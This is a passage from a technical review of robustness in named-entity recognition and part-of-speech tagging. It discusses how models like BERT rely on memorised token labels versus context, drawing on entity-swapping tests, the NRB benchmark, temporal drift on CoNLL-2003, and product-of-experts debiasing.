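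Another possibility is that mention permutation teaches a model to label any out-of-place string as a mention, because it sees thousands of different out-of-place strings in training and all of them are mentions. This uses context, but it wouldn't help with real names. The conclusion is plausible, and it agrees with the finding of Ma and colleagues that examples with easy names add little to robustness. Establishing it would require scoring both models on the same test positions.

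### Fewer sentences or fewer names

When Lin and colleagues kept all the names but only some of the sentences, F1 for people, organisations and political units rose little beyond about 30% of the sentences, but F1 for facilities, which are much rarer, kept rising. When they instead kept all the sentences and varied the number of names, more names continued to help. They infer that a pretrained encoder needs only a moderate amount of text to learn the context patterns, and that extra training data mainly supplies names.

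A less favourable interpretation of the flat curve is that the model makes little use of context, so it would gain nothing from more contexts. Repeating the reduction on data with mention permutation would distinguish between the two interpretations, because the model could then rely only on context.

### New names in old sentences

Changing names only in the test data shows how an existing labeller treats new names, whereas retraining shows what a model can learn. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) kept the original training data and changed only the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set. They collected 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries. For each country, they replaced every person's name in the test set with one of the 20 names at a time and averaged the results. The table shows BERT's scores for labelling the words in people's names.

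| Names in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.4% | 99.7% | 99.1 |
| Russia | 98.4% | 99.3% | 98.9 |
| India | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.6 |
| Nigeria | 98.2% | 90.2% | 93.8 |
| United States, difficult | 98.1% | 88.5% | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 85.8% | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 98.0% | 84.2% | 89.8 |

The difficult American names include Native American and African American names, as well as names that are also places or ordinary words, such as "Madison" and "Brown". The sentences are the same in every row, so differences in the results can only come from the names or from how well they fit the sentences. BERT missed about 2% of the words in the original names and 16% of those in Vietnamese names.

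An older network built on fixed word vectors had F1 scores of about 38 on "Trinity Washington" and "My On", two of its worst names. "My" and "on" are English words that are rarely part of a name in the training data, so these errors look like the token-label shortcut. The same network scored 98.4 on "Alex Mikhailov", so not every foreign name was hard. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the scores depend on which names appeared in the training and pretraining data.

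They then replaced organisations and places as well, swapping each organisation for one of the same kind, such as a bank or a sports team. With Vietnamese names throughout, BERT's F1 fell from 94.4 to 88.2 and the older network's fell from 91.2 to 73.6. The older network made errors even where the context made the correct label clear. It labelled "Tien Phong" as a person after "the Italian newspaper", and "Ha Long Bay" as a person after "bottom team".

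Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, ran similar tests on three widely used libraries, Stanza, spaCy and Spark NLP, using the OntoNotes test set. Their simplest test replaced every person's name with "Dodo". Stanza's F1 for people hardly changed, from 93.3 to 93.0, but Spark NLP's fell from 93.1 to 83.0. With Thai women's names, all three scored between 80 and 84. Stanza therefore handled "Dodo", which is unlikely to be the name of anyone in the data, but lost more than 12 points on the Thai names, so performance depends on what the new name looks like as well as on whether it is new.

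F1 fell more for places than for people. Replacing countries and cities with Irish place names, such as "Beijing" with "Galway" in a sentence about ring roads, cut F1 for places from about 95 to between 68 and 73. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that memorisation may be a reason, since 75.7% of the words in the original test places also occur in training, compared with 61.2% for people. But the place replacements were also less natural, so part of the drop may come from sentences that no longer make sense. Towns replaced countries, and for places of two or more words the software added suffixes to a place name, which did not necessarily produce a real place.

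In each person-name test, the overall F1 of all three libraries fell by less than 4 points, because people are only one of the 18 types in OntoNotes. A large loss on one type can therefore cause only a small drop in the score for the whole test set.

### Labelling from context alone

In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how well a model can label names from context alone. They compared BERT with a version trained and tested on single words, and with one that had to label each word while a placeholder hid it. The table gives word-level F1. The models in the WikiGold column learned from CoNLL-2003 news and then labelled Wikipedia text, so that column includes a distribution shift. MUC-6 is another news dataset.

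| System | CoNLL-2003 | WikiGold | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Older network, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |

Word-only systems outperformed context-only systems on all three datasets. On CoNLL-2003, even the lookup table did better than both context-only systems. The word-only BERT scored 22 points lower on WikiGold than on CoNLL-2003, while the context-only BERT scored about the same on both. Only 41.6% of the name words in WikiGold occur in the CoNLL-2003 training data, compared with 64.6% of those in the CoNLL-2003 test set.

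The context-only scores for BERT are rough. Agarwal and colleagues used the placeholder only in testing, so BERT had not learned to handle it, which may have lowered its scores. But they hid only one word at a time. When they hid "Institute" in "Yangon Institute of Technology", the rest of the name was still visible, which made the task easier than labelling from only the words around the name.

Context can be a shortcut too. About a third of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set are teams in sports results, which follow a pattern like "France 0 Italy 1", but none of those in WikiGold are. In MUC-6, 35% of the words in people's names follow a title such as "Mr.", compared with under 3% in CoNLL-2003. A model that learned these patterns perfectly would lose much of their benefit on a new source, and the older context-only network lost half its score on Wikipedia.

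To test whether people do better than the older context-only network, Agarwal and colleagues took 200 CoNLL-2003 sentences and hid one word in each that the network had labelled wrongly. They asked three annotators per sentence for the hidden word's type. The majority answer was right in 47 cases (23.5%) and wrong in 111 (55.5%), and the other 42 had no majority. For example, annotators took the hidden word in "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini" to be a person, but it was "Italy". They could not agree on the hidden word in "any deal between Newmont and ___ Fe", which was "Santa". The training counts for "Santa" don't help identify its type either.

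The 23.5% figure comes only from cases where a network had failed, so it doesn't measure people's general accuracy. People were right on 17 of 20 words that the network had labelled correctly. The network found 52% of the name words in the test set, so if these rates hold generally, people would identify very roughly half of all name words from the sentence alone.

When people saw only the word and no sentence, they were right on 132 of the same 200 cases, or 66%. This is the strongest evidence that a labeller needs the word itself. In more than half of the sampled cases, the context led most people to the wrong answer, and a labeller that relied on context over the word would have made the same mistake. The sample favours words over contexts by design, but it also shows that often no amount of training on context would solve the difficult cases.

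BERT correctly labelled, from context alone, about half of the words that people could not identify. It may have learned patterns from the training corpus that people don't know, such as the layout of the corpus's sports reports.

BERT could combine evidence from the word and its context better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical system that picks the right answer whenever the full, word-only or context-only BERT gives it. Its F1 was 96.5 on CoNLL-2003 and 90.1 on WikiGold, compared with 92.5 and 75.2 for the full BERT. The hypothetical system's scores are upper limits, since one of the three models will sometimes be right by luck. But the gap on WikiGold suggests that under distribution shift the full model often fails to use evidence that it could extract from the word or the context separately.

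### Memorising random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used part-of-speech tags to measure how easily a classifier can memorise a label for every word. Their classifiers were probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on an encoder's vectors without changing the encoder. Researchers use probes to find out what the vectors represent, but a probe with high accuracy may have learned only the usual tag of each word.

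Hewitt and Liang designed a control task in which context is useless and a model can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to the real tag frequencies, and relabelled the whole corpus so that every occurrence of a word had the same tag. A majority-label tagger would correctly tag every word it had seen in training. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

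The next table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained encoder that predates BERT, on *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

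All four probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but their accuracy on the random ones differed by up to 29 points. We can therefore learn almost nothing from ordinary accuracy about how well a classifier can memorise. The probe with 1,000 hidden units predicted the random tag correctly for 92.8% of words, which means that ELMo's vectors still identify the word itself very well, even though they represent words in context. Dropout, a common method for limiting overfitting, did not reliably make the hidden-layer probes more selective.

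A labeller that fine-tunes its whole encoder has far more capacity than these probes, so it could learn a lookup table. Control tasks can't show that it does, though, because context helps predict the labels in real data but not in a control task.

Two later papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity. In a control task, "love" is either always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. This makes control tasks a poor comparison for real tagging, but suitable for measuring memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the more serious objection that accuracy on random tags depends on the encoder as well as on the probe. This accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. A difference in selectivity between two encoders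 may therefore mean only that one of them makes words easier to identify.

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer of seven encoders, except for Igbo. Selectivity was low in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. They did not extend the method to names, because it isn't obvious how to assign random labels to names of several words. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), linear probes of Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger language model, predicted the grammatical form of Russian words with a selectivity of 52 points at the first layer and 66 at the last. The task and language differ from Hewitt and Liang's, so the figures aren't comparable, but they show that a modern model's vectors let a probe do much more than look up a label for each word.

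### Position in the sentence

Label counts can be skewed by a token's position in the input as well as by the word itself. Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Technical Report*, found that more than half of the people in the CoNLL-2003 training data appear within the first five words of their sentence. Encoders can learn this pattern because they receive information about position, which BERT gets from a learned vector for each place in the input. In one example, BERT correctly labelled "Bitar" as a person, but changed the label to organisation when another sentence came first.

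One experiment measured the effect without changing any words by repeating each test sentence up to ten times in a row and scoring each copy separately. On CoNLL-2003, BERT's F1 was 90.7 on the original sentences and 88.4 on the tenth copy. ELECTRA, a similar encoder, fell from 91.0 to 83.9, and GPT-2 fell from 79.2 to 43.3, though its results varied widely. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT lost less than a point on English web text and about 4 points on tweets.

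Position may not be the only cause, because a tenth copy also follows nine copies of the same sentence, an input no model will have seen in training. Ben Amor and colleagues partly checked this when they retrained BERT with randomly shifted position numbers and otherwise unchanged sentences. Its score on the tenth copy rose from 88.4 to 89.6, so position seems to explain about half of the loss on CoNLL-2003. On OntoNotes, where BERT lost 2 points, the same training did not help.

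Position bias can affect the results of tests that add text to study the token-label shortcut. Adding a sentence before a name to make its type clear also moves the name to a later position, and the two changes may have opposite effects. Putting the sentence after the name avoids this shift.

### How far to trust artificial text

Replacing names in a fixed set of sentences is a good way to establish cause, because the edited test set differs from the original only in its names, whereas two natural test sets differ in other ways too. When BERT misses eight times as many words in Vietnamese names as in the original ones, we know that the change of names caused the extra errors.

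However, we don't know which property of the names is responsible, because most replacements change several at once, such as a name's rarity, its length and the usual labels of its words. The token-label shortcut is a strong candidate for "My On", but for an invented name a different explanation is at least as likely.

Some edited sentences may have no clear right answer, as in the CrossCategory sets of Ma and colleagues, and none of the experiments that replaced names tested how well people label the edited sentences. Using natural sentences with difficult names, such as those in the NRB test set from *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021), reduces this problem.

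The size of an effect in artificial text is even less certain than its cause. Lin and colleagues checked their results on natural text by collecting Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs and books, whose titles can be almost any phrase. They trained BERT on 5,000 of these sentences, and only 27% of the test mentions also occurred in training. Recall was 86.3% on seen titles and 71.1% on unseen ones. This gap of 15 points is larger than the 10 points in the original ACE2005, as they had predicted, but only half the 30 points they found with random strings. They point out that titles have capital letters and often follow phrases such as "in the film". Random strings lack the capital letters, so they make unseen names look harder to recognise than they usually are.

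## Tests on natural text with new names or unusual uses

*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar et al., 2021) introduced the NRB test set, which takes its sentences from Wikipedia instead of using artificial text. Each sentence contains a one-word name used for a type of entity it rarely refers to. In one, Gonzales is a small city in Louisiana, and in another, Madrid is a politician who wins her first campaign.

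To find such sentences, Ghaddar and colleagues started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. The page for "Bromwich", for example, links to a town, a football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich. The researchers looked up each article's type in Freebase, a public database, and assumed that the name had this type throughout the article. They kept a sentence only if the widely used Stanford tagger gave the name a wrong type with a confidence above 0.85. A second tagger, given only the surrounding words, also had to favour the right type by a clear margin.

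In "Bromwich made his NRL debut for the Melbourne Storm", the Stanford tagger labelled "Bromwich" as "organisation" with a confidence of 0.97. The context tagger gave "person" a probability of 0.58 and "organisation" 0.30. A human reader checked the selected sentences and removed the 1.3% in which the label was wrong or the context did not reveal the type, leaving 5,275 sentences.

WTS, a control set of 5,192 Wikipedia sentences, uses the same names as NRB but in roles that both taggers labelled correctly. For example, Obama is the president in WTS and a Japanese city in NRB. The contexts in WTS give little evidence of a name's type, since the context tagger's scores for its two most likely types had to be within 0.1 of each other. The table gives F1 for models trained on CoNLL-2003 or OntoNotes.

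| Model | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS | OntoNotes test | NRB | WTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network with Flair vectors | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 | 89.1 | 33.7 | 94.0 |
| Older network with ELMo vectors | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 | 89.4 | 34.3 | 94.9 |
| Older network with BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 | 87.3 | 43.1 | 92.0 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 | 88.2 | 75.3 | 94.2 |
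| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 | 89.9 | 75.4 | 95.1 |

The five models' scores span about one point on the ordinary CoNLL-2003 test but 48 points on NRB, where the model with the best ordinary score does worst. Picking one of the three types at random would score about 33, so the networks with Flair and ELMo vectors did slightly worse than guessing when trained on CoNLL-2003. We would expect this if they relied mainly on the name and it pointed to the wrong type.

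The high WTS scores show that the models can handle Wikipedia text and recognise these particular names, which rules out two simpler explanations for their errors. The models also correctly found where the name starts and ends more than 99% of the time, so that wasn't the problem either. A fine-tuned BERT trained on CoNLL-2003 scored 23 points lower on the same names in an unusual role than in a usual one.

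### What the NRB gap measures

The problem is smaller in everyday text than those 23 points suggest. Ghaddar and colleagues set their thresholds to pick out about 5,000 of the hardest cases from 440,000 candidate names, so NRB covers 1.2% of the candidates. BERT-large got roughly 1,300 of them wrong, or 0.3% of all candidates. This is a minimum, because BERT must also have made errors in sentences that the thresholds excluded. Still, across these Wikipedia articles, BERT would make such errors on far fewer than one name in four.

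The selection method also favours some models over others. A sentence entered NRB because the Stanford tagger failed on it, and models similar to this tagger will tend to fail on the same sentences. The older networks may therefore look somewhat worse than they would on a set chosen without a tagger.

Neglected context explains most of the errors better than outdated label shares do, unless the training odds for these names were extreme. The human reader removed few sentences, so the context must be strong evidence in most of NRB. The context tagger's odds for "Bromwich" were only about 2 to 1 in favour of "person", and on the training data a 9-to-1 record as an organisation would rightly outweigh them. But that tagger was a crude language model that looked at sequences of five words, and a human reader can tell from "made his NRL debut" that Bromwich is a person.

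Ghaddar and colleagues do not report those odds, which is the main gap in the evidence. Without training counts, we don't know how many of the names occur in CoNLL-2003. Any model pretrained on a lot of English will associate "Gonzales" with surnames, whether or not an annotator ever labelled it. NRB therefore partly measures associations from pretraining or from the form of the name, rather than the token-label shortcut in the strict sense.

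Pretraining seems to help as well as harm. When Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from random weights, keeping only its pretrained input vectors, its NRB score fell into the older networks' range. They attribute BERT's advantage to its pretraining task, in which it predicts hidden words from their context. However, the older network with BERT vectors used the same pretraining and scored only 38.3. The advantage appears only when developers fine-tune the encoder itself. A larger encoder did not help, and neither did training on OntoNotes, which has four times as much data.

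The pattern holds in other languages. Ghaddar and colleagues machine-translated both sets into seven languages and discarded sentences that were not preserved when translated back into English. Fine-tuned BERT models scored between 54 and 72 on the translated NRB and between 86 and 96 on the translated WTS. All these models are from 2020 or earlier, so the scores describe that generation of encoders.

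### Words in an unusual part of speech

*A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova, 2024) introduces a comparable test for parts of speech. The researchers extracted about 67,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that groups its examples by part of speech, so the correct label for one word in each sentence is known. They removed ambiguous cases by hand, then kept only the 2,227 sentences where at least one of four standard taggers had mislabelled that word.

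Three of the four taggers were trained on the Penn Treebank, which includes the *Wall Street Journal* text used in most tagging research. The fourth, the Brill tagger, was trained on half of the Brown corpus, a collection more than fifty years old. Wahde and colleagues also tested a neural tagger that had not been used to choose the sentences. The table shows the taggers' accuracy.

| Tagger | Penn Treebank | Brown corpus | Wiktionary set |
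|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 90.3% | 96.6% | 47.3% |
| Hunpos | 98.7% | 91.9% | 48.2% |
| Stanford | 96.7% | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| Perceptron | 97.4% | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Neural tagger | 97.8% (as published) | not tested | about 87% |

The first four scores in the last column mean little, because the set consists of those taggers' failures. The neural tagger's 87% is more informative. Its error rate on this set was about six times its published rate, even though the Wiktionary set uses broader classes, which are easier to get right. But the published rate covers every token, including punctuation and words like "the", while the Wiktionary set consists almost entirely of verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. A fair comparison would need the tagger's accuracy on ordinary examples of these classes.

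Some errors seem to come from the shortcut. In "When you quiet, we can start talking", the neural tagger and two others failed to label "quiet" as a verb. The two others labelled it an adjective, its more common class. Other errors must have a different cause. Two taggers labelled "clung" a noun in "Seaweed clung to the anchor", although "clung" is always a verb. They had probably seen the word too rarely in training to learn its class, or had never seen it.

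In other cases, the majority label is unclear. Three taggers labelled "bear" a noun in "How does this bear on the question?", but without the training counts we don't know whether "noun" is its majority label in financial news, which uses both "bear market" and "bear the cost". Looking up the counts for all 2,227 words, as HardEval does automatically, would show how many of the errors match the majority label. Until someone does this, the set shows that taggers fail on simple sentences, but not why. On a later poster, Suvanto concludes that part-of-speech tagging is "not as solved as claimed". That is fair for unusual uses, but a set made of failures can't show how common those uses are.

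### The same news agency, 24 years later

*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) tests models trained on the CoNLL-2003 data on recent news, without selecting for difficult cases. Nearly all the articles in the original test set are Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters stories from the same three days in 2020, matched the total number of tokens and annotated the names under the original rules. To check that they were applying the rules in the same way, they re-annotated the original test set and reached an F1 of 95.5 against the original labels.

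They fine-tuned more than 20 models on the old training data, most of them five times with different random seeds. The table gives F1 for ten of these models. T5 is a language model that writes out the sentence with tags around the names, and LUKE is a version of RoBERTa designed for tasks that involve names.

| Model | 1996 news | 2020 news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network with fixed word vectors | 91.0 | 72.6 | −18.4 |
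| Stanford tagger | 88.3 | 76.6 | −11.7 |
| Older network with ELMo vectors | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
| Older network with Flair vectors | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.2 |
| BERT-base | 91.4 | 87.7 | −3.7 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 89.9 | −1.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.1 | 93.1 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 92.6 | 93.2 | +0.6 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.0 |

Models that scored about the same on 1996 news differed widely on the new test set. RoBERTa-base and the first network in the table are about a point apart on the old test set and more than 20 points apart on the new one. Liu and Ritter conclude that models have improved more since 2003 than the standard scores suggest.

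They tested two explanations for the losses. One, that two decades of tuning had overfitted the models to the old test set, is unlikely. With such overfitting, gains on the old test set should shrink on the new one, but each extra point on the old set went with about 2.7 extra points on the new one. They also reshuffled the CoNLL-2003 articles into new training and test portions, and most models scored higher on the reshuffled test portion than on the original.

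They favour the age of the pretraining text as the explanation. They trained new ELMo vectors on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of the original text, which was largely news from 2007 to 2011. The ELMo network's F1 on 2020 news rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on 1996 news hardly changed. With Flair, the same replacement raised the 2020 score by 1.1 points and lowered the 1996 score by 1.6, so the gap between the two scores narrowed largely because the network did worse on old news.

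The evidence for RoBERTa is thin. Liu and Ritter continued pretraining thirteen versions of it, each on news from a different year between 2007 and 2019, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the year and the relative change in F1. But all thirteen scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on 2020 news, a range similar to the variation between training runs. The correlation also falls to about 0.3 if 2019 is left out.

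Liu and Ritter do not separate seen names from unseen ones, and they leave the question of which changes in the text matter to future work. Their ELMo experiment still gives a rough limit on how much of the loss could be due to outdated label counts. New vectors recovered 3.7 of the 5.3 points that the network had lost, even though the labelled data, and therefore the token-label counts, stayed the same. Most of the loss must have come from the network's unfamiliarity with recent language, or at least from something that familiarity can overcome.

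When Liu and Ritter trained the Flair network on 10% of the 1996 data, its F1 was 9.0% lower on 2020 news than on 1996 news. With 90% of the data, it was 5.9% lower. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the shortcut, because more examples of outdated label shares should have widened the gap if those shares were its main cause.

RoBERTa may have gained slightly because the 2020 test set is easier, so the gain doesn't prove that old labels are harmless. The 2020 sentences average 23.6 tokens, compared with 12.7 in the 1996 set, which gives a model more context. The 1996 set also contains many tables of sports results, which account for more than half of its people and organisations, though Liu and Ritter report that removing these tables did not affect their results. To measure the effect of old labels directly, one would have to train RoBERTa on labelled news from 2020 and compare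 its score on the same test with that of the model trained on old labels.

Liu and Ritter cite supporting evidence from a 2022 study by Agarwal and Nenkova, which found that a labeller based on RoBERTa did not deteriorate on tweets from 2014 to 2019. More recent papers still treat change over time as an unsolved problem. *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares ways of giving a labeller the date of a historical text and tests whether the model actually uses it. In old documents, though, scanning errors and differences between languages add to the changes in names.

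*KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand new Korean words, reviews earlier findings that new names and changes in the meaning or frequency of existing words can affect a model. Of these, only the changes in existing words can cause labelling errors through outdated label counts.

### Moving to another kind of text

In the part-of-speech table above, every tagger also did worse on the corpus it was not trained on, by between 2.7 points (Stanford) and 6.8 points (Hunpos). The change of domain may not explain all of this drop. The test samples were drawn at random from each corpus and may include sentences from the taggers' training data, which would inflate each tagger's score on the corpus it was trained on. The two corpora also use different tag sets, which Wahde and colleagues had to map onto common classes, and any mismatch in that mapping counts as an error.

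A low score for recognising names in a new kind of text may not be caused by the shift. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam scored Stanza, spaCy and Spark NLP separately on each genre in OntoNotes, all of which were in the training data. F1 was about 90 on news for all three libraries, between 80 and 83 on weblogs, and between 71 and 78 on telephone conversations. If a model trained on news scored 90 on news and 70 on telephone conversations, most of the 20-point difference would probably remain even if the training data included telephone conversations.

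The overall score also depends on the mix of entity types. In the same tests, F1 was about 95 for countries, cities and states but between 53 and 74 for events. A model will therefore score lower overall on a genre that mentions more events, even if it handles each type as well as before.

Results for separate groups of tokens are more useful than an overall score. When Bernier-Colborne and Langlais held out one genre of OntoNotes at a time, BERT's error rate rose much more on tokens with an unusual label than on unseen tokens. If the new genre were just harder overall, we would expect errors to increase in both groups. This is the best evidence from natural text that a shift especially increases errors on tokens whose usual label is wrong. However, the training sets also became smaller, and results on unseen tokens inside names did get noticeably worse.

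### What would isolate the shortcut

A single score on text from another year or source can't separate the effect of the label shares from changes in topic, style, name forms and annotation rules. NRB comes closer to separating them because it uses the same name in two roles, but it doesn't put different names in the same context. BERT may have failed on "Gonzales is a small city in Ascension Parish" because of the name, or because such descriptions are rare in the news stories it was trained on.

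Testing each name in each context would settle this. The table below does so with two contexts adapted from NRB, assuming that "Gonzales" is usually a person in the training data and "Madrid" is usually a place.

| Context | Gonzales | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is a small city in the south" | usual label wrong | usual label right |
| "___ won her first campaign in 1978" | usual label right | usual label wrong |

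Let *A* be the accuracy on the two cells where the usual label is right, and *D* the accuracy on the two where it is wrong. Each name and each context contributes once to *A* and once to *D*. A name with an odd form or a context with difficult grammar therefore lowers both by a similar amount, and the difference *A* − *D* measures how strongly the prediction depends on the name's usual type. With a few hundred names and contexts, the estimate would be fairly precise. Each context must be one where a human reader would accept either name, which excludes sentences that reveal who or what is meant.

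The encoder's pretraining could still affect the result, since Madrid is a city in most of the text used to pretrain any model. To measure the effect of the labels alone, researchers could choose names whose usual label in the training data differs from their usual meaning elsewhere, such as a city that a sports corpus nearly always labels as a team. Alternatively, they could change the labels of some names in the training data, retrain the model, and check whether *A* − *D* changes only for those names.

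Any such test also needs a baseline for how much a model's predictions vary under harmless edits. In an example from *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, by Srinivasan and Vajjala, a labeller correctly marks "Syria" as a location in a sentence about a "costly blunder by Syria in four minutes". Replacing "Syria" with "Hyderabad" changes the label to "organisation", which looks like an effect of the name. But if "minutes" is then changed to "hours", the label changes back to "location".

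One fine-tuned encoder had an F1 of 0.91 on the full CoNLL-2003 test set. F1 fell to 0.84 when Srinivasan and Vajjala replaced the names of people and places with invented ones. It also fell to 0.84 when they kept the names and had a language model replace up to three other words in each sentence. The drop on new names alone is therefore not evidence that the model depends more on names than on context. On WNUT-2017, a set of social media posts full of rare names, replacing the names raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.64, presumably because the invented names were more ordinary than the real ones.

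## Remedies that change the training objective

A labeller learns each word's usual label because doing so lowers its training loss, so one remedy is to change the loss and leave the data alone. Product of experts does this by training the main model jointly with a bias-only model, a predictor that sees only the suspected shortcut. Kim and Kang use the token-label distribution as the bias-only model. For each training token, they combine the two predictions as

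*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*),

where *p* is the main model's probability for each label and *b* is the token's share of each label in the training data. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss of *p̂* by adjusting the main model, while *b* stays fixed. At test time, Kim and Kang drop *b* and use *p* alone. Because *b* already supplies the usual label during training, the main model gains little by learning it too.

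The gradient on a label's score is still the predicted probability minus the target, with *p̂* now replacing *p*. Suppose there are three labels and an untrained main model gives each a probability of 1/3. Multiplying *b* by equal numbers and renormalising doesn't change it, so *p̂* = *b*. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct label's score for a word that carries one label 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

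| Training example | *b* for the correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with its usual label | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Word with a rare label | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

In ordinary training, both examples start with the same influence, but with product of experts, the rare use has about fifty times as much as the usual one.

The "Jordan" example shows what a well-trained main model learns. In the training data, the odds for "a letter from Jordan" are 9 to 4 in favour of a person. The label shares supply odds of 9 to 1, so the main model has to supply odds of 1 to 4, which is the evidence from the context. Once *b* is removed, the main model gives "place" a probability of 80%.

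Dropping *b* amounts to assuming that all of a word's labels are equally common. For this phrase, the debiased labeller does better than the ordinary one if fewer than 80% of the uses of "Jordan" in the new text refer to people, and worse if more do. A developer who knew each label's share in the new text could do better than both by multiplying these shares in at test time.

The formula gives a zero gradient for any word that has only one label in the training data. For "epithelial", *b* is 1 for O and 0 for B and I, so *p̂* is right whatever the main model predicts. As intended, the model no longer learns that "epithelial" is always outside a name. But it also learns nothing directly from the many words that really are never part of a disease name, or from any word that occurs only once. Kim and Kang smoothed the shares slightly in five of their six settings because too strong a penalty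 can hinder learning, but their smoothing would only lower a share of 98% to about 97%.

A token that never occurs in training has no label shares, which causes no problem at test time because *b* is not used then. But such a token also produces no gradient during training, so the method can help with it only indirectly, through the main model applying what it learned about contexts and word forms from other tokens.

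### More unseen names, and more false ones

Kim and Kang tested the method on two encoders and three datasets, averaging five training runs for each. The table shows scores before and after debiasing. The first three columns of scores give recall.

| Model and dataset | Seen name | New name, known concept | New concept | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, NCBI-disease | 95.5 → 94.2 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 84.1 → 86.1 | 86.7 → 85.0 | 88.6 → 87.5 |
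| BERT, NCBI-disease | 95.0 → 93.1 | 79.0 → 80.0 | 70.7 → 73.2 | 83.8 → 82.0 | 85.6 → 84.5 |
| BioBERT, BC5CDR diseases | 93.3 → 92.3 | 74.9 → 77.1 | 73.7 → 74.7 | 82.4 → 80.4 | 84.3 → 83.3 |
| BERT, BC5CDR diseases | 91.5 → 89.9 | 64.0 → 66.2 | 63.4 → 64.7 | 78.5 → 75.7 | 79.9 → 78.3 |
| BioBERT, BC5CDR chemicals | 97.8 → 97.1 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 87.0 → 88.2 | 92.1 → 91.2 | 92.6 → 92.1 |
| BERT, BC5CDR chemicals | 97.0 → 96.6 | 72.4 → 73.7 | 81.1 → 83.9 | 89.8 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 89.0 |

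In every row, recall on unseen names rose, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, while recall on seen names fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points and F1 fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Debiasing therefore closed only a small part of the gap between seen and unseen names.

On BC5CDR diseases, the reported percentages imply that the debiased BioBERT found about 27 more unseen mentions and lost about as many seen ones, which left its overall recall at 86.3%. The drop in precision corresponds to about 110 more false names. Kim and Kang's error sample suggests that label counts caused around 150 of BioBERT's misses on this dataset, so the gain on unseen mentions was less than a fifth of those misses.

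Kim and Kang sampled 100 cases that the original BioBERT labelled correctly and the debiased one did not. In 23 of them, the debiased model's prediction was abnormal. Fifteen of these predictions were not noun phrases, such as "Loss of", five left off part of a name, as in "apical ballooning" without "syndrome", and three included a comma or a parenthesis. One of the abnormal predictions was "infarcted", an adjective that had only the label O in training. The zero gradient for single-label words would explain this error, because the training objective does not directly penalise the main model for labelling "infarcted" as a disease.

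The method did better on a set of rare diseases. Kim and Kang took names from a database of rare disorders and kept eight that BioBERT failed to recognise even in a sentence defining the disease. They then measured recall on these names and on "COVID-19" in biomedical abstracts, using the same lenient scoring as in their COVID-19 test.

| Name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| precocious puberty | 71.1% | 90.0% |
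| VACTERL association | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| African iron overload | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| geographic tongue | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| PMM2-CDG | 29.0% | 34.6% |
| pinta | 50.6% | 55.0% |
| bejel | 45.5% | 49.8% |
| COVID-19 | 45.7% | 47.3% |
| 47, XXY | 1.0% | 2.1% |

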